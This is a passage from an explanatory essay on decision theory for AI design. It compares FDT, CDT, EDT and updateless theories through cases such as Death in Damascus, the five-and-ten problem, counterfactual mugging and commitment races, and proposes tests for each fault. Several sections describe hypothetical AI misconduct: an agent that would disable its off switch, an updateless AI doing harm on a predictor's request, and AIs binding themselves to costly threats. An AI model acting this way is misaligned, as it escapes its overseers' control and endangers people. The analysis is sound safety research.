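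Death in Damascus shows how FDT and CDT differ in what they imagine when an agent considers an act. Death keeps an appointment book based on perfect predictions of where people will be. A woman in Damascus learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and she values survival at $1,000,000. An FDT agent supposes that if her decision function returned "flee", the book would list Aleppo and fleeing would not save her, so she stays and keeps the $1,000. A CDT agent holds the book's entry fixed as she considers each act, so whichever city she expects to choose, she prefers the other.

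Suppose someone then offers her, for $1, a random coin that even Death can't predict. Tossing it to choose her city would give her an even chance of escape, worth about $500,000, so an FDT agent would buy it. Although the CDT agent believes that Death will certainly find her, she turns the coin down because her calculation treats Death's location as independent of hers, which gives her at least an even chance without it.

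FDT's weakness is that its formula needs a graph that already records how a change in one function's output would affect everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares use a graph because nobody knows how to define the operator they would have preferred, which would take any logical statement and work out what the world would be like if it were true. Pearl showed how to work out causal graphs from observation and experiment, but there is no such method for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

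An agent cannot avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if it had been built with a different function. The predictor read the function the agent actually has, so the agent would also have to suppose that the predictor had read the different one. That amounts to supposing that the agent's actual function behaves differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people handle such suppositions fairly well. Mathematicians reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and most people can tell when somebody is predicting them. This is evidence that workable shortcuts exist, but a programmer would still have to figure out how to code them.

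### Which node each theory changes

The difference between the theories is easier to see in a graph with two layers. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives every ordinary variable a second node for its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the rule has an arrow to the decision and another to the mechanism behind the prediction, because the predictor bases her prediction on how the agent chooses.

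| Theory | Formula | What happens in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U \| decision, observations] | The decision is evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction |
| CDT | E[U \| do(decision), observations] | The do-operator cuts the arrow from the rule, so the prediction stays fixed |
| FDT | E[U \| do(rule)] | The change in the rule affects both the decision and the prediction |

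Changing the rule isn't enough for cooperation with a copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the change may affect only one player. Suppose both players' rules are compiled from the same source code. Altering the compiled program on one machine leaves the other player unchanged, while altering what the source code compiles to wherever it exists changes both. MacDermott and colleagues call a model that uses the second kind of change logical-causal. They describe FDT as CDT amended to choose a rule without conditioning on observations and to use logical instead of physical causation.

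A designer could adopt either amendment alone, or apply the first one to EDT. This gives six theories, where "updateless" means choosing the rule without conditioning on observations:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem, both boxes transparent | Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperates |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defects |
| FDT with conditioning on observations | One box | Both | Cooperates |
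| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defects |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperates |

The theories also need different information. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an EDT agent can learn what it needs by observing what similar agents chose in the same problem and what they got. A CDT agent needs something like a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns acts in a way no predictor could foresee. For FDT, nobody can yet describe, even in principle, an experiment that would reveal the logical dependences.

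Updateless EDT matches FDT in every column and needs only correlations, so MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute. They think the two differ only on problems that philosophers consider questionably defined, such as the smoking version of the gum case. The difference may still matter to a designer, because a faulty computer running updateless EDT could refuse extra cooling, as the EDT agent's successor did.

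### Searching for proofs

A designer could try to do without the graph. The environment can itself be written as a program that computes the agent's payoff, and the agent's program is a part of it. Any consequence of the agent's returning a particular option is then a fact about programs, which a mathematician might prove. Soares and Fallenstein turn this into a procedure. It starts with a finite list of options, a finite list of outcomes, descriptions of both programs, and a set of axioms such as those of ordinary arithmetic:

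1. Take the best outcome on the list.
2. For each option in turn, look for a proof that if the agent's program returns this option, the environment's program returns this outcome.
3. If such a proof exists, choose that option and stop.
4. If no option has one, go to the next-best outcome and repeat.
5. If the outcomes run out, choose the option that comes first alphabetically.

In a version of Retro Blackmail where the AI has no chance to rewrite itself, the possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The procedure starts with the best outcome, 0, and looks for a proof that returning "pay" leads to it. If the AI's program returned "pay", the blackmailer's copy of the program would too, and she would release the virus, so there is no such proof. The procedure then tries "refuse". If the program returned "refuse", so would the copy, and the blackmailer would never release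 the virus. This proves that refusing leads to 0, so the procedure chooses to refuse.

The procedure didn't need the copy's location as an input, because the proof has to locate the copy inside the blackmailer's computer and show that it returns the same answer, however she has stored it. This removes much of the work that FDT's graph leaves to the designer.

The procedure defines a good choice, but no computer could carry it out in full, because no program can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. The procedure also works only when outcomes follow with certainty, not when they depend on chance. It may also fail when other agents in the environment are searching for proofs about what it will do, because its axioms may be too weak for the proofs it needs.

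Unlimited computing power wouldn't fix another fault in the procedure. Suppose someone uses it to judge a program that ignores its input and always returns Low. The options High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, so the best choice is High. It is easy to prove from the axioms that this program never returns Med. In standard logic, a false supposition implies anything, so "if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3" can also be proved. The search therefore picks Med as the best option if it tries Med before High, and gets the right answer only if it happens to try High first.

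The procedure doesn't have this fault when it judges its own options. Soares and Fallenstein give an argument for this from the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Suppose the procedure chose Med because it had proved from the axioms that it never chooses Med. It would then have proved something false. If the axioms are consistent, this can't happen, so the procedure reliably finds the best option for which it can prove an outcome.

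A self-improving AI would also want to judge other programs, such as an old subroutine that might be worth replacing, but the protection does not apply to those judgments. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if a program that always returns Low "chose" High. They also ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. Replacing proofs with probabilities would let the procedure handle chance, but it brings back EDT's problem with acts that have probability zero.

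### The five-and-ten problem

A slightly different search can mislead an agent about its options. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and the environment's. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the $5 it gets x, and if it takes the $10 it gets y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it takes the $5.

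The trouble comes from this statement, S: "If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0." Suppose the agent can find a proof of S. Then it takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is also true, because its condition is false. So if S is provable, S is true, and the agent can prove this from its own axioms. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. A proof of S therefore exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

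Everything the agent has proved is true. The environment's code also lets it prove that if it takes the $10, it gets $10. Both statements about the $10 are true because the agent never takes the $10. Its mistake is to treat a logical "if" as a prediction of what would happen if it took the $10.

The best-first procedure correctly takes the $10. It begins with the $10 outcome and would take the $5 only if it could prove that doing so yields $10. If it found such a proof, it would take the $5 and get $5, contradicting the proof, so no such proof exists if its axioms are consistent. It can easily prove that taking the $10 yields $10.

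Another safeguard is to make the agent take any option that it proves it won't take. Researchers call this playing chicken with the universe. If the axioms are consistent, the agent can't find such a proof, because finding it would make the proof's conclusion false. The agent therefore can't prove S, because S and the environment's code together imply that the agent doesn't take the $10.

Playing chicken makes it harder to prove that an AI is safe. A designer might want to prove that the AI will never choose some dangerous option on its list, such as disabling its off switch. But if the AI could find that proof using its own axioms, it would disable the switch. So the designer can't have a proof that the AI could find, and would have to use stronger axioms than the AI's or keep the dangerous option off the list.

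The designer could instead have the agent occasionally act at random, so that it never considers any act impossible. But as with EDT, what happens after a random act may be a poor guide to what would happen if the agent chose that act deliberately. She could also have the agent assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't proved. Garrabrant and colleagues published a method for this, logical induction, in 2016, but it doesn't settle which facts should change when the agent supposes that its own program returns a different output.

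A tester can look for the five-and-ten problem by asking an agent what it would get from each option, including those it rejects, and comparing the answers with the environment's code. An agent that expects $0 from taking a $10 bill has the fault, even if it chooses well for some other reason.

### Whether there is a fact about which algorithm a machine runs

The philosopher William MacAskill objects to FDT's starting point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the two calculators run different algorithms. If it marks positive numbers in the foreign country, the calculators run the same algorithm. The foreign calculator is physically the same in either case. MacAskill concludes that there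 is no deeper fact about which algorithm a machine runs, and so none about which machines run an agent's algorithm.

Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether algorithms exist as objects. They claim only that some things would be different if the agent's function had a different output, and they allow for calculators that differ in design. This covers the foreign calculator, because if an ordinary calculator gave a different answer to a sum, the foreign one would too, with its sign reversed, whatever anyone called the algorithm. This seems a good answer to the example, but it moves the difficulty to the graph, which has to record what would be different.

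A related objection is that FDT agents are deluded because they act as though they could control mathematical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a deterministic CDT agent also imagines things that can't happen, since it compares several acts but can perform only one. The objection therefore applies equally to both theories, although CDT's graphs are still much easier to obtain.

### Programs that are similar but not identical

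Most predictors don't run exact copies of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent can recognise its own algorithm when someone has rewritten it in another programming language or deliberately scrambled it. They also consider an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma who isn't a copy but whose move depends on the agent's, matching it 80% of the time and doing the opposite otherwise. Other programs may be correlated with the agent without referring to it, and a full theory would have to specify how each of them changes.

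A mistake in an FDT agent's graph can change what it does. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that recognises the 80% link values cooperating at 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and defecting at 3 − 2 × 0.8 = 1.4, so it cooperates. If its graph omits the link, it treats the opponent's move as fixed and defects, as a CDT agent would. A tester could check for such mistakes by having the agent play against its own code, then against the same code translated into another programming language. If it cooperates only in the first game, it recognises copies by how their code is written.

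MacAskill also argues that FDT's recommendations change at an arbitrary point. Suppose some physical trait makes people take one box and also, by a purely mechanical process, puts the million in box B. This is like the gum case, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. Now suppose that a simple creature looks at the trait and fills the box accordingly, and that we replace it with cleverer and cleverer creatures until we reach a full predictor. At some point in this sequence, FDT switches to recommending one box. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much.

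Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model of an agent still depends on the agent's decision function, but more weakly. If dependence comes in degrees, value need not jump suddenly. With Newcomb's usual prizes, the agent should switch to one-boxing when supposing the output "one box" raises the probability of the million by 0.1 percentage points. The two choices are worth the same at that point, so choosing wrongly in a case near it makes little difference to the expected payoff. However, applying FDT still requires judging how strongly a crude predictor's guess, perhaps based only on a person's nationality, depends on that person's decision function, and FDT has no rule for working this out.

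### Choosing a known loss

An agent following FDT may also accept a loss that it knows it could avoid. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a version of Counterfactual Blackmail in which paying costs the agent $1,000 and refusing costs it $1,000,000. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the agents that would refuse. An agent that would refuse then loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, and one that would pay loses $1,000.

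The FDT agent therefore refuses, even when the threat has arrived and it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. It loses $1,000,000 when it could have paid $1,000. It would pay only if her error rate were above 0.1%. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which it pays, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so they probably meant 0.11%.)

MacAskill's version has higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box is free, and the right box costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put a bomb in the left box if she expected the agent to take the right one. She made only one error per trillion trillion predictions. The agent can see the bomb, and has a note from her saying she expected it to take the right box. The agent will never meet a predictor again. An FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death to save $100.

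MacAskill thinks this violates a very weak requirement, that an agent certain of each option's outcome should take the best option. A defender of FDT can reply that almost every agent disposed to take the left box finds it empty and saves $100, and only one in a trillion trillion sees a bomb. Judged before the prediction, the disposition is worth having unless the agent values its life at more than $100 × 10²⁴. MacAskill can answer that the agent who has seen the bomb isn't choosing for the others.

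A designer chooses for all of them, since she writes the code before anyone predicts it. But she has reason to doubt that any predictor is so accurate. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a coin toss decided the bomb's placement. A disposition to take the left box then carries a 1 in 20,000 risk of death. Taking that risk for $100 is worthwhile only to an agent that values its life at less than $2 million. An FDT agent that started with her doubts would make the same calculation, and could well take the right box. An agent that started out too confident in predictors would take the left box even with the bomb in it.

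Schwarz gives a less violent example in a 2018 essay, *On Functional Decision Theory*. A man is deciding whether to have children, and is certain that they would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist in misery than not exist. If FDT's output were "don't have children", his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable. A CDT agent in his place has no children and is happy.

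A defender can say that this comparison leaves out everyone who was never born because their father chose not to have children, and that the man counts existing as a gain. Schwarz's argument is strongest from the man's own position, since he already exists and nothing he does could change that. As with Mary's bets on baseball, the two sides disagree about which agents to compare.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT seems to match or beat its rivals on fair problems, and they admit that they can't yet define "fair" precisely. They describe a game in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes any player who makes the same choice as the copy. An FDT player always loses, while a CDT or EDT player might win. The game looks fair by Yudkowsky's earlier test, because the punishment depends only on what the player does. Yudkowsky and Soares think the proper comparison is with a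 game that punishes CDT agents for matching a copy of a CDT agent, but they know of no general way to convert one game into the other.

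## Choosing policies in advance: the starting prior, threats and commitments

An agent that waits for a threat to arrive before comparing its options is still vulnerable, even if it treats its choice as the output of an algorithm. In Counterfactual Blackmail, such an agent pays, because by then refusing is worse for it than paying. The second proposed change to the standard theories, updatelessness, moves the choice earlier. The agent uses its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything, to pick a complete policy, and then performs the act that the policy assigns to whatever it observes.

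In Counterfactual Blackmail, a policy of paying leads to the virus and costs the agent $100 million. Refusing keeps the virus away and costs nothing, so the agent refuses, even if the virus turns up anyway. Soares and Fallenstein describe the agent as acting as though it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. The researcher has to work out what the agent would do on seeing the virus, so the agent's choice matters even when no virus exists.

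Another argument for choosing policies in advance is that it never does worse than updating. An agent that chooses policies can always pick the one that imitates an updating agent, while an updating agent can't imitate every policy. This holds when policies are evaluated using the starting prior. If that prior is badly wrong, the agent may pick a policy that does much worse in the real world than updating would have.

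### Why Retro Blackmail needs both changes

A CDT agent that chooses policies still pays in Retro Blackmail. It treats what the researcher's copy of its original code would do as fixed, and if the virus comes, paying costs less than refusing. The same agent refuses in Counterfactual Blackmail because the researcher reads the agent's own code after it has chosen its policy, so the policy causes her forecast.

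Combining policy choice with logical counterfactuals solves both cases, because an agent that considers refusing then supposes that the copy refuses too. The table assumes that the agent has no chance to rewrite itself:

| How the agent chooses | Counterfactual Blackmail | Retro Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Picks an act by causal reasoning after the threat | Pays | Pays |
| Picks an act by logical counterfactuals after the threat | Pays | Pays |
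| Picks a policy by causal reasoning | Refuses | Pays |
| Picks a policy by logical counterfactuals | Refuses | Refuses |

The last row describes updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Functional decision theory has the same two features. Others, including the philosopher David Gauthier in 1994, had already argued for judging whole policies.

### Dai's proposal

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being the AI's decision algorithm. Its input contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output. Its designer has given it a list of programs that the universe might be, each of which calls the algorithm somewhere, and preferences about how those programs run. For each possible output, the algorithm works out how the programs would run if it returned that output on this input. It then returns the output with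 the highest expected utility.

The algorithm never sets a program's probability to zero because of an observation. If a program never gives it the present input, and its output has no logical effect on that program, the program adds the same amount to the value of every option and so doesn't affect the choice. The result then matches ordinary updating. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the AI must state the probability that each ball removed will be red. After one red ball, the best answer is 4/9, the same as for an agent that updates. The two methods differ only when the agent's response to one observation matters in a world where it observes something else, usually because somebody there is predicting it.

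Dai leaves two large problems open: how to build the "mathematical intuition" routine that judges the consequences of the algorithm's outputs, and how to translate human preferences about the world into preferences about programs. His first version also chose its response to each input separately, so two responses could get stuck in a poor combination, as the red and green button presses did. In 2010 he had the agent choose its complete policy at once.

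### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes the case that best shows what an updateless agent gives up. A completely honest predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid her $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and she asks for the $100. The agent hadn't heard of the game before the toss, and it will never meet her again.

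Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays the $100 after learning that the coin landed tails. If the predictor is fallible but equally reliable about payers and refusers, paying is still the better policy as long as her accuracy exceeds 50.5%.

People who would refuse point out that the agent gets nothing for paying. Nesov stipulates that there is no other world in which the coin landed heads and the agent collects, so they can say that the $10,000 belongs to a situation that never happened. They can also adapt the answer that Schwarz and other causalists give about Newcomb's problem, and say that an agent may be lucky to be disposed to pay and still act foolishly when it pays.

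One argument for paying is that, if the coin had landed the other way, an agent that refuses to pay would learn it had missed $10,000 for that reason and would wish it were the kind that pays. Since both results were equally likely, it should want to be that kind of agent, which means paying when asked. Another participant compared the case to a lottery. A neighbour spends $100 on your behalf on a ticket with an even chance of winning $10,000. The ticket loses and he asks for his money back. Most people would pay him, though others replied that people would be paying to protect a friendship, which nobody has with the predictor.

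A symmetrical version makes refusing look worse. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 for certain, and one that always refuses gets nothing. I think this is a strong argument for choosing policies in advance, but it doesn't settle Nesov's case, because an agent that pays in the symmetrical version receives the money, while one that pays in his version only loses $100.

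A designer who writes the code before the toss expects to gain $4,950 more from an AI that pays than from one that refuses. But the same disposition could lead to much worse acts than giving away $100. One participant imagined the predictor saying that on heads she would have explained how to build a friendly AI, and then asking for 15 murders. Another said he would agree if he really trusted her. A third answered that anyone who seems to face such an offer is more likely to have gone insane than to be facing a real one. An updateless AI whose prior gave such offers significant weight could do real harm to benefit people in a world it knows doesn't exist.

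### Which prior to start from

A designer would do better to include what she already knows in the AI's prior, even if a prior with as few assumptions as possible seems safer. Suppose the coin landed tails last year and she has read about it. If she leaves this out of the prior, the AI will pay $100 on a bet that she knew was lost before she wrote the code. In the discussion of Dai's proposal, one participant suggested that an AI should act as if its creator had unlimited time to write down the best output for every possible input. This ties the policy to the creator's knowledge and preferences, but the AI still has to work out what she would have written.

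The prior also has to say which predictors the agent might meet. A participant in the discussion under Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused to pay in the original game. Let p be the prior probability that the agent meets No-mega instead of the original predictor:

Value of a policy of paying = (1 − p) × $4,950

Value of a policy of refusing = p × $10,000

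Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. If the prior treats the two predictors as equally likely, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing $5,000, so an updateless agent with this prior refuses even after meeting the original predictor. Some participants objected that No-mega's existence becomes irrelevant once the original predictor has appeared, but an updateless agent doesn't discard possibilities based on what it observes.

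It can still learn from experience if its prior allows for the truth. Suppose the predictor repeats the game with a new toss each time, and the prior gives even odds to a fair coin and a coin that always lands tails. After n tails in a row, the two terms for paying again are as follows, leaving out a factor of one half that they share:

Expected gain if the coin is fair = $4,950 ÷ 2ⁿ

Expected loss if it always lands tails = $100

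The gain is about $155 when n is 5 and $77 when n is 6, so the agent pays six times and refuses the seventh request. If the prior gave the crooked coin a probability of one in a million, the agent would pay 26 times. If the prior gave it zero probability, the agent would keep paying as long as the predictor kept asking. The prior could easily give zero probability to a possibility that the designer never thought of.

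New evidence can't help when every request concerns the same toss. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) begins with a predictor who keeps returning to ask for money over a single coin flip. With Nesov's sums, an updateless agent that had already paid 50 times would have lost $5,000, and would pay again. Under its prior, the policy that included those 50 payments had an expected value of $247,500. An observer would see an AI giving away its money every day even though it knows the coin landed tails.

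A tester can look for this problem by offering the AI bets on facts that it now knows but that its prior treats as uncertain. If the AI accepts sure losses that its designers would not have agreed to in advance, the prior lacks something the designers knew.

### Tossing a digit of pi

Nesov's predictor could use a mathematical fact instead of a coin flip. Suppose she asks the agent for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is even. If the digit is odd, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid her had the digit been even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each result a probability of one half, so a policy of paying again has an expected value of $4,950.

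An agent that calculates the digit before choosing its policy, and finds that it is even, refuses. This makes knowledge expensive. Judged before the calculation, an agent that is going to check first should expect nothing from the game. If the digit is even it will refuse, and if the digit is odd the predictor will find that it would have refused on finding an even one. (This supposes that the predictor can make sense of a false statement about pi, which is the difficulty with logical counterfactuals again.)

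A designer therefore has to decide how much the AI may calculate before its prior becomes fixed. The more the AI calculates, the more of these bets it gives up, but calculating less leaves it with a policy based on guesses about things it could easily have worked out. For example, an AI that fixed its prior before multiplying 678 by 987 could end up paying out on a bet that the answer is 669,168, long after it had learned that the answer is 669,186.

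An AI that does all the calculations but ignores some of the answers needs a rule for deciding which ones to ignore. If the rule depends on the answers, they have already affected the AI's policy. Otherwise, the AI had to choose the rule without knowing the answers, and may ignore one that it badly needs. For example, the AI would have to calculate the digit for a customer who asks for it but disregard it when the predictor asks for money, and somebody would have to foresee every such case.

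The person offering the bet may also have calculated the digit beforehand. Let q be the prior probability that she picked this digit because she knew it was even. Paying is then worth (1 − q) × $4,950 − q × $100, which is positive unless q is above about 98%. If the reward were only $300, a fair game would be worth $100, and the agent should refuse once q exceeded 50%. An AI with a trusting prior could lose a lot of money to people who calculate the answer before offering a bet, so a tester should include offers based on facts the other party could have looked up.

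### When the better predictor gets less

Soares and Fallenstein use a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011 to show that an agent can lose by predicting its opponent. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely.

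The human doesn't know how UDT works in detail, but has heard that it is a very good predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, since 1 is the most it can still get. He writes 9, and the agent runs its simulation, sees the 9 and writes 1. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

Choosing a policy over observations doesn't prevent this, because the agent observes nothing during the game. It learns the human's number by calculation, much as it could learn a digit of pi, and then treats that number as fixed when choosing its own. To avoid this, it would need to choose its own number before finishing the simulation.

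Suppose the agent decides to write 5 whatever the human does, and let z be the probability that the human would foresee this and write 5 as well. If he doesn't foresee it, he writes 9 and both get nothing. The decision is worth 5z dollars on average and giving way is worth $1, so the decision is better if z is above 20%. But the agent has to estimate z without looking too closely at the human, because it would learn from a good enough estimate that he has written 9.

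A tester can have an AI play the game twice against the same kind of opponent, once with access to the opponent's code and once without. If the AI earns less when it has the code, it is letting its opponent exploit its predictions.

### Commitment races

When both players understand this, each wants to settle its own move before it learns the other's. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who judge acts only by their consequences can rush to bind themselves this way, with disastrous results. They will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat, so whoever commits first can control what the others do.

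His simplest example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out her steering wheel, the other has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash. Suppose the payoffs are these, with the agent's own listed first:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Agent goes straight | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

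An agent can commit to going straight before it knows anything about the other driver. It can also wait, find out whether she has committed, and swerve. Two drivers who both wait will both swerve. Let c be the probability that the other driver commits without looking:

Value of committing = 3 × (1 − c) − 10c = 3 − 13c

Value of waiting = 2 × (1 − c) + 1 × c = 2 − c

Committing is better if c is below 1/12, or about 8%. Two agents that each put c at 5% expect 2.35 from committing and 1.95 from waiting. Both therefore commit and get −10, even though each chose the best policy by its own prior. Either could have avoided the crash by learning more about the other, but it would have expected to be the driver who swerves.

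Kokotajlo stresses that "first" refers to how much each agent has worked out about the other when it commits, not to clock time. Two AIs could therefore race before they had any contact, if each was thinking about what the other would do. Becoming updateless is itself part of the race, because an agent that fixes its prior makes many commitments at once. He says he once resolved to be updateless himself and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it.

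AIs can end up fighting even if they aren't greedy. In another of his examples, two AIs think for a while about game theory, then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet, each is committed to treating the other as an aggressor.

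The two standards can conflict. Suppose two AIs have to divide 10 units of energy, the first can use at most 6, and both get nothing if they don't agree. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 3.75 for the first and 6.25 for the second. If the first AI insists on the Nash solution and the second on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they demand 11.25 units in total and both get nothing, even though either rule would have been acceptable if both had adopted it.

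Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AIs might carry out costly threats even if people rarely do today. An AI could bind itself more firmly than any person can by altering its code, and could prove to others that it had done so. Threats may be harder to retaliate against, and concern for reputation may restrain AIs less. Humans also make brutal threats, especially where no authority can stop them. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Caspar Oesterheld made the related point that the most straightforward expectation is for states to have the conflicts they already have, with AI making some of the decisions. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disaster is likely, and says he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

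### Waiting and revising

One remedy is to make an AI think for longer before it commits. Both drivers in the example would gain if both waited, but each does better by committing if it expects the other to wait. Kokotajlo expects this pressure to make AIs commit much sooner than they otherwise should, when they are less wise than they could be. A designer can still make her AI always wait. In the example, her AI would never crash, but it would get only 1 against an opponent that commits, while the opponent would get 3. If everyone knew about its rule, everyone would commit against it, and it could lose most of its resources over many dealings.

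Another proposal requires a delay before any commitment becomes binding. During the delay the other parties can respond, and at the end each party may confirm or withdraw its commitment, depending on what the others have done. This can start a new race over the confirmations, and it protects only parties that have all accepted the same procedure.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted in April 2025, claimed that an artificial superintelligence could escape the race by not simulating its rivals until it had committed. Within days its author reported a possibly fatal flaw. He kept a weaker claim, that if both sides commit to demands that overlap slightly, his method would prevent a disaster.

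An AI could limit such damage by sometimes accepting an offer that it considers unfair. In the energy example, the first AI thinks that 5 units each is fair, and the second offers it 3.75, keeping 6.25. If the first AI accepts such offers slightly less than 80% of the time, the second gets just under 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 units on average, so it gains nothing by demanding more than 5. Most of the deals still go through. However, both AIs have to include this flexibility in their commitments before they know that their ideas of fairness differ.

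*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) deals with commitments that an AI makes before it has thought of everything relevant. When the AI becomes aware of a new possibility, it retroactively adds that possibility to its prior, then follows the policy that would have looked best from the revised prior. A LessWrong entry that Demski revised in May 2026 describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

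In counterfactual mugging, an open-minded agent still pays after the coin lands tails, because its original prior already included that result. If somebody then points out that No-mega might exist, and the agent decides that its prior should have given No-mega a 40% chance, it stops paying. An agent that had permanently fixed its original prior would have to keep paying.

This seems better than treating the first prior as final, especially for a seed AI, whose early versions will have overlooked a great deal. But somebody has to specify how to distinguish a new possibility from ordinary evidence about an old one. The AI also has to assign the new possibility a probability while trying to ignore things it already knows. A blackmailer could exploit this by describing possibilities under which the AI would have wanted to pay. A refusal to pay discourages threats less if the AI can more easily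 reconsider it.

### Making conflict less harmful

The remaining proposals accept that AIs may sometimes threaten each other, and try to reduce the damage. A surrogate goal is an extra preference that a designer gives an AI so that a threat can be aimed at something harmless. Suppose the designer makes the share-trading AI dislike the publication of a meaningless number as much as losing $150 million. A blackmailer can then threaten to publish the number instead of releasing a virus. If the AI refuses and the blackmailer publishes the number, nobody loses any money.

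The AI has to respond to threats against the surrogate exactly as it does to threats against its money. It would lose more to blackmailers than before if it gave in more readily, and they would go back to using the virus if it gave in less readily. The surrogate also must not attract extra threats. Releasing the virus after a wrong forecast would cost the blackmailer $150 million, while publishing a number costs her nothing, so she might threaten to publish one to AIs that she would otherwise have left alone.

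A safe Pareto improvement applies the same idea to both sides. It changes how AIs settle a conflict so that each side does at least as well as it would have without the change, whatever the AIs would have chosen. In Chicken, the two designers could agree to replace the crash with a harmless substitute worth 0 to each of them. The AIs would choose as before, but if both went straight, each designer would get 0 instead of −10. The designers don't need to know how often that will happen or agree on who should swerve.

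The AIs must go on choosing as if a crash meant losing 10. If they used its new value, committing would be worth 3 × (1 − c) and waiting 2 − c, so committing would be better whenever c was below 50%. They would then commit far more often, and get 0 in cases where they would otherwise have got 2. A self-improving AI might notice that the crash is harmless and stop treating it as a loss, so each designer would need some way to check that the other's AI still treats it as one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026.

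### Dai's later doubts

Dai himself no longer thinks that UDT clearly solved the problem. His 2023 post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, lists difficulties he had hoped he or others would resolve, including commitment races and logical counterfactuals. Dai, who has mostly stopped working on decision theory, wrote that most of these problems were wide open.

One difficulty is that UDT gives the agent fixed preferences about whole histories of the world, while people seem to care especially about what happens to themselves. Suppose a selfish person learns that he will wake up as two copies, and that one of them can pay $100 to give the other $1,000. Beforehand, he wants that copy to pay, but if he wakes up as that copy, he no longer wants to. A designer can avoid this conflict in an AI by giving it preferences only about the world as a whole, but the AI may still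 have to serve people whose preferences are partly about themselves.

Another difficulty is that a CDT agent can have good reason not to become a UDT agent. Suppose three UDT agents and one CDT agent are randomly paired to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the payoffs used earlier, and nobody can tell who is who. Each UDT agent meets another UDT agent two-thirds of the time, so it averages 2/3 × 2 = 4/3 if they all cooperate, compared with 1 if they all defect. They therefore cooperate. The CDT agent defects against a cooperator and gets 3. If it became a UDT agent, all four would cooperate and it would get only 2.

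A commenter on Dai's post replied that this isn't a serious problem for UDT, because the CDT agent benefits from others' mistaken belief that its choice is linked to theirs. A UDT agent that knew it was the exception could also defect and get 3. Dai still found the case puzzling, and asked how UDT could count as a clear advance if a CDT agent has good reason not to adopt it. For a designer, the result depends on how well other agents can identify her AI's decision theory, because UDT agents that could recognise the CDT agent would defect against it and leave it with 1.

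## Restricting the system so that a simpler decision theory is safe

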